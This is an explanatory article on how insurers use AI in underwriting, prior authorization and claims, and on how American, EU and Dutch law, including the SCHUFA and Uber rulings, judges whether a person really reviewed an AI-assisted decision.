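# How insurers can show regulators and courts that a person reviewed an AI-assisted decision

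## What does the software do in an insurance decision, and what does the reviewer do?

Insurers make two main kinds of decision about a customer. An underwriting decision settles whether the insurer will sell someone a policy, and at what price. A claim decision settles whether it will pay a claim for, say, a car repair, a kitchen fire, a death or medical treatment. Software now contributes to both. In an AI-assisted decision, software predicts, scores, recommends or drafts, and the insurer says that a person then decides. The reviewer is the underwriter, claims adjuster, fraud investigator or medical director (a doctor working for the insurer) who, according to the insurer, made or approved the decision.

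Most disputes are about adverse decisions, meaning refusals, reductions, terminations, surcharges and cancellations that the customer may contest. Insurers usually respond that a qualified person applied a written criterion, such as a policy term or a clinical guideline. How well anyone can check this depends on what the software did before the reviewer saw the case and how much was left for the reviewer to do.

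State regulators have the best count of how many insurers use such software. In the United States, the states regulate most insurance, and their commissioners work together in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers, most of them large, between October 2024 and January 2025. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 84% of them used AI or machine learning somewhere in the business. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, compared the health answers with those from other lines of insurance and found that 92% of health insurers used such software, planned to or were exploring it, against 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. The ranking is approximate because the health and life surveys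 counted generalized linear models, a statistical method that actuaries have used for decades, while the motor and home surveys left them out. The answers were also self-reported, and the sixteen states had promised not to use the health answers to judge anyone's compliance with the law.

### An application for life insurance

When a 45-year-old woman applies for a life policy, software first compares the product, the sum insured and her age with the insurer's limits to see whether she can skip the medical examination and the blood test. The insurer also buys data about her, typically her prescription history, her driving record and the industry's shared file on earlier applications. Some insurers buy data before this first step. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) covers 30 American life insurers, and of the 17 that answered a question on this point, 47% ordered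 credit attributes before the first step and 41% ordered criminal history.

The insurer then runs a rules engine, which applies fixed if-then conditions, or a predictive model, which estimates her risk from data on past customers. About two-thirds of the companies use one or both. Of the applications they processed in 2024, 12% qualified for a path with no underwriter, 47% qualified for an accelerated path that keeps an underwriter but can drop the examination, and 41% went through traditional underwriting. The first two figures are for applications that qualified, so the share that software approved alone may well be smaller than 12%. The median time to a decision was 7 days for accelerated underwriting and 22 days for traditional.

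On the accelerated path, the underwriter sees the purchased data and the tool's output, then accepts the applicant, sets a price class, asks for more evidence or declines. In another Gen Re survey, 81% of insurers selling group cover through employers have a system that can approve an applicant without a medical underwriter, according to Insurance Business' *Automation surges in US group medical underwriting*. Life insurers that answered a 2023 NAIC survey listed automated denials as well as automated approvals among their uses. Home insurers can now enter the type of home, the age of the roof and the location into a model that returns the probability of a loss during the policy period, according to Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026).

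Not all insurers use AI regularly in underwriting. Pacific Life, a life insurer, surveyed more than 100 underwriting and insurance executives for 2026. Lisay reports in *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* that about 20% said AI was fully part of daily work, and a further 24% used it regularly as decision support.

### A claim for treatment

Suppose a 78-year-old man breaks his hip. He has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. His hospital wants to move him to a nursing facility for rehabilitation, but the plan requires prior authorization, which is approval before treatment.

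Software may have helped prepare the request itself. Hospitals use AI tools to document services with codes that raise their payment, while some health insurers rely more on AI to catch bills they consider unwarranted, according to The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026). The insurer's software turns faxed pages into data, picks out the clinical facts and compares them with the coverage guideline. One insurer told the NAIC that its vendor, Cohere, also uses a model to estimate the probability that a request meets medical necessity, the test of whether the patient needs the treatment under the plan's definition. The model bases this estimate on patterns in past authorizations that clinicians reviewed. If the probability is above a preset threshold, the system approves the request. Otherwise a clinician reviews it, often with a software-made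 extract of the medical record on the screen. Since January 2026, most public-sector health plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days, as Undark (2026) reports.

Insurers report using AI far more to approve requests than to deny them. Of the 76 companies in the NAIC survey that sell individual health policies, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 had it in operation. For denials, the numbers were 9 and 4. Insurers have a legal reason for this difference, since some states forbid software to deny care. Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* explains that in Maryland only a physician, or a panel that includes one, may make an adverse decision about treatment. Health insurers there must also report whether they used software in making such decisions, under the Maryland Insurance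 Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025).

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites the NAIC survey as showing that 37% of large health insurers use AI for prior authorization. That percentage matches the survey's table only if it includes companies that expected to start within a year; 18 of the 93 companies already had such a tool in operation. Data from the 29 companies in the individual market suggest a higher share, so the real share at the start of 2025 was between a fifth and two-fifths. The survey also left out Medicare Advantage, where some of the best-known disputes began.

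The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a trial of AI-supported prior authorization in six states this year. In Washington state, one contractor approved 47% of the requests it decided through March 30, according to the advocacy newsletter Health Care Uncovered. That rate alone is not enough to determine how many refusals began with the software or how many were wrong.

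Once the man with the broken hip is in the facility, his plan keeps checking whether he still needs to be there. A model may use the records of earlier patients to forecast how many days he will need. nH Predict, the tool at issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, is one such model. After he goes home, the bills arrive. Software matches procedure codes to diagnosis codes, and it may flag a mismatch, propose a cheaper code or refer the claim as possible fraud. Of the same 76 insurers, 18 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to move claims to cheaper codes, and 38 to detect and refer suspected fraud, with 22 fraud systems in operation. If the plan refuses payment, software may also draft the letter. Mello and colleagues found vendors selling tools that generate both recommendations and correspondence.

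For motor claims, software estimates the damage, separates simple claims from complicated ones and scores each for fraud. An adjuster then settles the amount. Of 193 motor insurers surveyed in 2022, 135 used AI in claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*.

### Four ways of dividing the work

The same software can leave a reviewer with a great deal to decide or almost nothing. Insurers usually divide the work between software and reviewer in one of four ways, and one claim can pass through several of them.

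Under automatic approval, software approves what it can and people review the rest. Several health insurers told the NAIC that they allow their vendors to automate approvals but never denials. This protects customers, but it also means that reviewers see only files the software did not approve, and they know it. *Underwriting's future is taking shape but risks remain*, a study by the reinsurer RGA, describes underwriters who make fewer but more important decisions. Its respondents worried that automated systems would take over the tasks on which new underwriters train. Life insurers do check automatic approvals. Of the companies in Gen Re's survey, 59% use random holdouts, pulling some applicants off the fast path to underwrite them in full, and 41% obtain doctors' statements after issuing some policies. Both controls are meant to find people whom the insurer should have charged more or refused,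 and would not find people it refused by mistake.

Insurers who speak of a human in the loop usually mean case-by-case sign-off, in which software makes a recommendation and a person approves or rejects it. The NAIC asked companies what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention, what share suggested an answer to a person and what share only supplied information. Of 84 companies, 54 reported that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention, and 57 had at least some that suggested an answer. These shares count every algorithm equally, though one can handle far more claims than another. One insurer complained about this, asking whether it should answer "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The larger doubt is whether the reviewer's judgment is independent. Mello and colleagues warn that a software-made summary can give a doctor a preconceived idea of the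 right answer before the doctor has read anything else. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

In batch sign-off, the software lists claims that failed some test, and a reviewer approves the whole list at once. That approval covers every claim, even those whose files the reviewer never opened. The best-known alleged example is Cigna's PxDx system, over which members have sued. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, note a rise in reports of AI-assisted blanket denials, particularly in Medicare Advantage. There is no public count of how many insurers use batch sign-off, and insurers have little reason to publish one.

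A person can also decide first and have software check the decision afterwards. Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI identified hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had missed, and it raised over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, according to the trade site PYMNTS. Because the reviewer's finding predates the software's output, it is much easier to show that the finding was the reviewer's own. The insurer loses this advantage if an adjuster agrees to pay and a fraud alert then stops the payment, because the refusal that follows is a new decision, which the reviewer makes after seeing the alert.

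### Why a prediction is not a criterion

A criterion is the written rule that the decision must follow. For the man in the nursing facility, Medicare's rule requires, roughly, that he need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, he can get only as an inpatient there. A reviewer applies the rule by finding facts about him, such as whether he can get out of bed safely, whether he still needs a nurse for his wound, and what the therapist wrote yesterday. The result depends on his condition on the day of the decision.

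A model uses data on other patients to predict how much care a patient will need. Suppose it forecasts 16 days and the forecast is accurate, with half of similar patients needing fewer days and half needing more. On day 17, half of those patients still need care, so a plan that stopped paying because of this accurate forecast would wrongly cut them off. Better data would not remove this problem, because the forecast does not establish whether a particular patient still qualifies on day 17. The plan can properly use the forecast as a prompt to review the patient's file on day 15.

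Other tools leave the same gap. When a procedure code does not match a diagnosis code, the patient may not have needed the procedure, or a clerk may have typed the wrong code. A high fraud score means that a claim resembles earlier suspicious claims, but the question under the policy or statute is usually whether this customer knowingly misstated something that mattered. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes products that learn patterns from past claims and use them to predict the insurer's coverage decisions. Such a model can predict very accurately what the insurer would have done and still repeat the insurer's mistakes. Mello and colleagues raise the same concern about tools that insurers train on past denials.

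Underwriting is a difficult case because an insurer can write a score into the rule, such as by declining every applicant who scores above 80. The prediction then becomes part of the criterion, and an applicant has to challenge the score's inputs or the legality of the rule.

### Who can contest a decision, and where

A customer normally starts with an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own decision. In health insurance the next step is often external review, in which an independent reviewer makes a new decision on the medical question. Holders of life, home and motor policies generally have no external review, so they go to the state insurance regulator or to court. Even without a complaint, regulators can inspect how an insurer treats its customers.

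The applicable law depends on where the coverage comes from. States regulate the policies that people buy for themselves and the group policies that employers buy from insurers. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals and Grievance Law 2024 Report*, a member in Maryland can take a denial of care to the regulator and then request a hearing to challenge the regulator's decision, while the insurer can only petition a court to review it.

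The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law that governs most employer benefit plans, displaces many of the claims that members could otherwise bring under state law. A member usually has to finish the plan's internal appeal before suing, and then sues mainly for the benefit itself. In many of these cases the judge decides only whether the decision was reasonable based on the plan's own file, so that file is unusually important.

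CMS regulates Medicare Advantage plans, which must cover what traditional Medicare covers. A member can appeal first to the plan, then to an independent reviewer, an administrative law judge, an appeals council and, for larger sums, a federal court. A patient whose plan is ending coverage of a nursing-facility stay can get an independent review faster.

A bad faith lawsuit alleges under state law that an insurer handled a claim unreasonably. Many states allow damages beyond the policy amount, so a home insurer that denies a $40,000 fire claim without a real investigation may owe far more than $40,000. ERISA generally prevents members of employer plans from bringing these lawsuits.

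Few people use any of these routes. In 2023, members of Medicare Advantage plans appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and plans overturned 81.7% of those appealed denials in whole or in part, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, that Carroll (2025) presented. So for every 1,000 denials, plans overturned about 96 at least in part, and members did not appeal 883. The same reversal rate may not hold for the denials that nobody appealed, since people may appeal the cases they expect to win. But the figures do show that plans often reverse a denial issued in a reviewer's name when a member appeals it.

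In the hip case, the denial letter has a doctor's name on it, and the plan's system stores the time at which she approved it. Both are evidence that she took part in the decision, but the patient's complaint is that nobody compared his condition on day 17 with Medicare's rule. Her signature would look the same whether she spent forty minutes on the therapist's notes or just clicked on a recommendation to end the stay. To tell which she did, an appeal reviewer, a regulator or a judge needs something from the decision itself that would be different if she had not applied the rule.

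## When does American law require a person to decide?

No American law requires a person to make every insurance decision. The laws that come closest apply to health insurance, mostly to denials based on medical necessity. Software may usually approve a request without human review. For home, motor and life insurance, few statutes specify who or what must decide.

State health laws vary widely in their wording, which determines what an insurer must later prove. In one state the insurer may need to show only that a doctor took part, while in another it must show that the doctor considered the patient's history and reached her own conclusion.

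### California: a professional must make the decision

Section 1367.01 of California's Health and Safety Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1367.01*, governs how health care service plans, the state's term for HMOs and similar insurers, decide whether care is medically necessary before, during and after treatment. Under subsection (e), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the request, may deny or modify a request for authorization for reasons of medical necessity. The subsection has already come up in litigation over denials that software helped produce.

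In 2024 California's legislature added AI provisions through Senate Bill 1120. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) shows that the act also amended a parallel section of the Insurance Code for other insurers that cover medical expenses. The new subsection (k) applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its product a rules engine. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that determination by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The tool must draw on the patient's own clinical information and may not base its determination solely on a group dataset.

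In California, a plan that issues a denial must explain its reasons, describe the criteria and give the clinical grounds. Its letter to the treating provider must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Each plan must file its review procedures with the state, including how it uses and oversees software. The regulator may inspect the tool and impose a penalty for each failure to comply. None of these rules requires the plan to record which documents the reviewer opened or what she found in them.

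### Arizona and Utah: independent judgment

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after June 30, 2026, applies when a health insurer denies a provider's claim, or directly denies prior authorization, on grounds of medical necessity. Before the denial goes out, the insurer's medical director must "individually review" it and exercise "independent medical judgment", and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The act does not mention AI, so the same duty applies whether the recommendation came from a model, a nurse or an outside review company.

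An earlier version of Arizona's act banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds, according to a summary by the state's House of Representatives. The final act replaced the ban with a duty on the medical director, a doctor, to review denials, so software or another person can still draft them.

The act adds no duty to keep records. According to a bill summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025), the medical director who made a denial already had to sign it, and the letter had to explain why the insurer denied the treatment. So an Arizona insurer must meet a demanding standard of review, but the document it must produce is still a signed letter. The cost of the extra review is also unclear. Moss, in *HB 2175*, a fiscal note on the bill, could not estimate its impact in advance.

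Utah will have a similar rule from January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), anyone who refuses preauthorization on clinical grounds must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Insurers must also tell the state's insurance department when they use AI to review requests.

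### Texas and Maryland: limits on the software

Texas Senate Bill 815 restricts the use of automated systems in utilization review, the process of checking whether care is medically necessary, for health plans issued or renewed since January 2026. A firm that conducts these reviews may not use an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The term covers any algorithm that uses data analysis to make, suggest or recommend a decision. The law exempts administrative support and fraud detection, and it allows the insurance commissioner to audit an insurer's use of such systems at any time.

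The word "partly" makes the Texas ban hard to apply when software recommends a denial and a doctor agrees after reading the file. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have stopped insurers from using software to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial or to assist in making one. The final act dropped those verbs from the ban, which suggests that legislators were willing to let software recommend denials. But the act's definition of covered systems still includes those that only recommend, and the act gives no test for when a recommendation becomes part of the decision.

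Maryland's rule is closer to California's. Under the third-reading text of the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), a software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" or replace the health care provider's role in the determination, and insurers must check the tool's performance at least quarterly. The governor approved the bill, and the General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025) page lists an effective date of October 1, 2025. Neither state's text explains whether software "delays" care when it sends a request to a queue for a person, though that reading would be odd because the queue is how the request reaches the person.

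### Software may not be the sole basis

A larger group of states forbids insurers to deny care based on the software's output alone. Nebraska has a typical rule, set out in Counsel Stack's *Nebraska § 44-5443* (2026), that an AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska enacts prior authorization reform law* reports that a physician must also make any adverse prior authorization decision. Insurers must disclose their use of such algorithms to the state, their network providers, their members and the public, as Morrison Foerster explains.

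Iowa's law, in force since July 2026, lets AI do the initial review but requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make a denial or downgrade. The insurer must give the treating provider a written attestation of that person's qualifications. Georgia's law, which starts in January 2027, requires a clinical peer to participate in a utilization review before AI can issue an adverse determination, and the AI may not supersede the peer's judgment.

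Alabama's law took effect on October 1, 2026. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes the law as expressly limiting AI to a supplemental role. A licensed professional must weigh any AI recommendation against the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's advice.

Washington State combines several of these approaches. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) prohibits AI from being the "sole means" of denying care and lists, in nearly the same words as California's law, what the licensed reviewer must consider. The denial notice must give the credentials and specialty of the provider who had "clinical oversight" of the decision, who is not necessarily the person who read the file. Insurers must also report each year what percentage of their prior authorization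 denials were aided by AI.

Colorado's law requires the most records. From January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), an insurer may not issue a medical necessity denial based solely on an AI system's output, without "human review and approval" by a competent professional and a review of the plan's coverage terms. Insurers must tell the state where in the process they use AI, how people oversee it and whether a person must approve a denial. The AI system must also produce and keep documentation and audit logs that demonstrate compliance with this section of the act. The logs will probably show what the system recommended and when someone approved it, but the act does not expressly require the reviewer to write down their clinical findings.

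Indiana and Illinois have laws on downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. In Indiana, an insurer can't downcode on medical necessity based solely on an automated tool unless a human employee or contractor has looked at the medical record. Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision from 2028, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

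These laws also differ in which software they cover. Nebraska's restriction applies to an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", which may not include a simple program that matches procedure codes with diagnosis codes. Cigna has said that its denial process "is not powered by AI" (WUSF, *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*, 2026), and if so, an AI-only law might not cover it. California and Maryland avoid this question by covering any software tool, and Arizona avoids it by regulating the doctor.

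### Fifty denials and one click

Batch sign-off shows how much these wordings differ. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a piece produced by a health software vendor, Knight describes reviewers who at least study the complex cases and check the rest for irregularities before signing off on a batch.

In a simpler case, software compares 50 requests with a guideline and lists them all as not meeting it. A medical director reads the list, which shows a code and a suggested reason for each patient, and approves all 50 denials with one click without opening any medical records.

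| What the law requires | Where | Has she complied? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not the sole basis | Nebraska | Arguably. The insurer can say that a physician made the decision. |
| Human review and approval, plus a review of coverage terms | Colorado, from 2027 | She approved the denials. Whether she reviewed them is doubtful, and she did not check the coverage terms. |
| Review of the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | California, Washington State | No. She looked at none of them. |
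| Individual review and independent medical judgment | Arizona | No. She reviewed a list and relied on its recommendations. |
| No automated system makes the denial, even partly | Texas | Almost certainly not, since the software did all the work of deciding. |

In Nebraska, a patient could argue that when a doctor adds nothing to the AI's output, the output is still the only basis for the denial. That is the better reading, because otherwise an insurer could comply by having a doctor click a button. The insurer could still dispute that reading in Nebraska, but it would have almost no argument under Arizona's wording.

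Suppose the medical director opens all 50 files, spends ten minutes on each and agrees with the software every time. She has probably complied in every state except perhaps Texas. She may also have deferred to the software throughout, and the 50 denials would look the same whether or not she had. Arizona's standard is harder to meet than Nebraska's and harder to check, because it depends partly on what the doctor was thinking.

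### The case for and against requiring a person

Supporters' main argument for these laws is professional responsibility. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington State's bill, wants only physicians to be allowed to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Warn of AI-driven Medical Claim Denials, Urge Legislators to Act* (2025) emphasises doctors' ability to make nuanced judgments about each patient. Colorado's legislature added that a denial should come from an identifiable clinician who is accountable for it. The idea is popular in both parties, and Washington State's bill passed both chambers without a vote against it.

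Nearly all of these state laws let software approve requests, so the burden falls on denials. President Trump argued in his executive order of December 2025 that excessive state regulation stops American companies from innovating, but that objection is weaker for laws that leave approvals alone. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January that AI is "never used for a denial". If that is also true of other insurers, most of them should already comply with a sole-basis rule.

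A better objection is that the laws may achieve little. A doctor who signs hundreds of recommendations a day satisfies the more weakly worded laws but protects almost no one, and her signature makes a denial look more carefully considered than it was. Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a doctor who sponsored Georgia's measure, is quoted in WSB Radio's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions* as saying that people should know "a human is reviewing claims". Patients get that assurance whether or not the review is any good. This is a reason to prefer laws that specify what the reviewer must consider.

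### Medicare Advantage and the WISeR pilot

Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state insurance law, except licensing and solvency rules. So the man with the broken hip cannot rely on his state's AI statute, but two federal regulations protect him.

The first, 42 CFR 422.566(d), applies when a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence and expertise in a field appropriate to the service, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, but does not need to have the same specialty as the treating doctor. The regulation does not mention independent judgment.

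Under the coverage rule, 42 CFR 422.101, the plan must base its decision on Medicare's coverage criteria, and it may write internal criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. It must also consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. This rule, more than the reviewer rule, would count against the doctor with the list of 50.

In February 2024 CMS published answers to common questions about how these rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use software to help decide coverage but remains responsible for following the rules. An algorithm does not comply if it decides from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In an example close to the hip case, CMS said a plan may predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital but may not end the care on the prediction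 alone. Before sending notice that care will end, the plan must reassess the patient and find that he no longer meets the criteria. A 16-day forecast and a doctor's approval would not show that the plan had reassessed him on day 17.

In late 2024, CMS proposed rules on the fair use of AI in Medicare Advantage, but it left them out of the final rule it published in April 2025. The final rule did confirm that a decision a plan makes while the patient is receiving the care counts as a coverage decision, which the patient can appeal.

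In January 2026, CMS began a trial of AI-supported prior authorization for certain services in traditional Medicare, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CMS announced that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision that a service does not meet Medicare's requirements. That promise does not specify how closely the clinician must review a request. The contractors earn a share of the spending they avert, so they have a financial reason to refuse requests. Health Care Uncovered reports delays, backlogs and patients waiting in pain for decisions, and calls for CMS to end the trial.

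### Plans and policies these rules do not reach

The largest gap is in employer coverage. Most American workers with health cover from their employer belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims and usually hires an insurer to administer them. ERISA preserves state insurance law but does not let states treat such a plan as an insurer. Two neighbours in Phoenix with cards from the same insurer can therefore have different rights. Arizona law requires a medical director to individually review a denial for the neighbour whose employer bought a policy, but it does not apply to the one whose employer funds its own plan. Illinois's downcoding law expressly excludes self-insured ERISA plans.

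Self-funded plans must follow ERISA's claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, which requires a health professional's involvement only on appeal. If the denial involved medical judgment, the person deciding the appeal may not defer to the original denial and must consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in it. A plan's own documents may promise a clinician's involvement in the first denial, and a member can try to enforce that promise.

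State AI laws differ in which publicly funded plans they cover. California's AI provisions apply to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, its Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, only where the state obtains the necessary federal approval. Washington State's act covers public employees' plans, and the legislature intends to extend the protections to managed care organisations as soon as feasible.

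Most of these statutes apply only to decisions about medical necessity. Even a plan they cover can usually let software refuse a request because a form is missing, a deadline has passed or the policy excludes the service. How an insurer classifies a denial can therefore determine whether a doctor must be involved.

Home, motor and life insurance mostly lack a comparable rule. Many states forbid insurers to refuse claims without a reasonable investigation, but do not require a person to weigh the results. Insurance regulators' guidance on AI calls for oversight but does not require a person to make every adverse decision. Florida came close to changing this for claims. House Bill 527 would have allowed AI only as an assistive tool and prohibited insurers from basing a decision to pay or deny a claim solely on it, but the bill died in the Rules Committee in March 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis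 had also proposed restricting AI in claims processing and letting a state regulator inspect the algorithms.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Trump's executive order seeks to override most state regulation of AI and threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose rules the administration considers excessive. States have still passed new laws, including seven on AI in health insurance in 2026, by Becker's Payer Issues' count. Republican-led Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Utah are among the states that enacted them.

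An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can sue a state, attach conditions to some grants or ask Congress to act. If Congress does act, state insurance laws are better protected than most state AI laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal statute does not displace a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. There is a strong case that this protection covers state rules on who may deny a health claim, so a federal AI law that never mentioned insurance might leave them in force.

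## What do European and British rules count as human involvement?

European law protects customers through privacy rules, which cover every kind of insurance, whether a home insurer refuses a burst-pipe claim or a health insurer refuses to pay for an operation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Most disputes are about the word "solely", because Article 22 does not apply if a reviewer played a real part in the decision.

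Where the article does apply, software alone may decide only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. An insurer relying on a contract or on consent must also let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the insurer also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. So a life insurer cannot justify an automated refusal based on an applicant's medical history just by arguing that the contract made it necessary.

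### When a signature is not enough

Under the guidelines on Article 22 that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a software-generated profile to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) points out that a company cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement".

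The medical director who approved 50 denials with one click would fail this test because she considered none of the patients' data, even though she had the authority and competence to reject the list. An insurer has some room to argue that her approval was enough under Nebraska's "sole basis" wording, but almost none under the European guidelines.

An insurer can prove a reviewer's authority and competence fairly easily, with its internal rules, the permissions in its claims system and the reviewer's qualifications, but it is much harder to prove that the reviewer considered the data. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends also looking at a reviewer's capacity, diligence and independence. Capacity matters because a reviewer who lacks time can't make much use of a formal power to override the software. Simmons & Simmons'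 *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from the EU's data protection supervisor, in which advisers were allowed to override a system's classifications but often could not in practice because of heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from their organisation. An insurer that relies on its reviewers' power to override should expect questions about how many files each of them handles in a day.

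The guidelines do not settle the harder case, in which she reads all 50 files and still agrees with the software every time. She probably counts as involved, since a careful person checking accurate software should mostly agree with it, but the insurer would need evidence that she was able and willing to disagree.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. A company that sells fraud scores to insurers could also say that its clients make the decisions.

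In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender has the final word. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be left without an explanation. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would owe her none because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

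The ruling depends heavily on the German court's account of how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another company could therefore bring evidence that its clients use its scores differently. Suppose a vendor flags 1,000 motor claims as likely fraud. If adjusters refuse 970 of them, the score looks like SCHUFA's. If they investigate and refuse 400, it looks more like a reason to investigate. The most useful evidence here is the override rate, the share of software recommendations that reviewers reject or change.

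A low override rate does not prove that the reviewers did nothing, because the software may have been right. The CJEU set no percentage, and it did not have to decide what would follow if a bank employee had carefully studied each application. But the case shows that a regulator may judge an insurer's reviewers by the pattern of their decisions as well as by the record of one decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the customer can ask to know

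In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A home insurer, for example, could tell an applicant that it would have offered cover if her roof had been ten years newer.

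The words "actually applied" are the hardest part for insurers to satisfy. If the score and the explanation do not match, as in this case, the company has to explain the difference. An insurer whose software drafts refusal letters therefore needs to check that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the refusal. If it updates its model every month, it also needs to know which version was running on the day of the decision.

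A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU ruled that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This right to an explanation covers decisions that fall under Article 22. By saying that a person decided, an insurer is often also denying that it owes the explanation, which gives it a reason to overstate what the reviewer did. The customer can still ask for her personal data, and the CJEU has treated a credit profile that a company created about a customer as data the customer could obtain.

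### The Uber and Ola judgments: proving that someone investigated

The most useful European cases on proof are the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2023 rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts because it had concluded that they had committed fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached that conclusion. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber replied that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

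The judges were not persuaded that the team's work was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the result as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" argument.

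BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the judges found Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' information requests, but that a fourth driver had not sufficiently shown this. So a company with weak evidence does not automatically lose every case.

The Ola drivers asked for, among other things, the "fraud probability score" that the company had given them. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on that day's three judgments, that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. In October 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber still had not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, a drivers' union that campaigned on the case.

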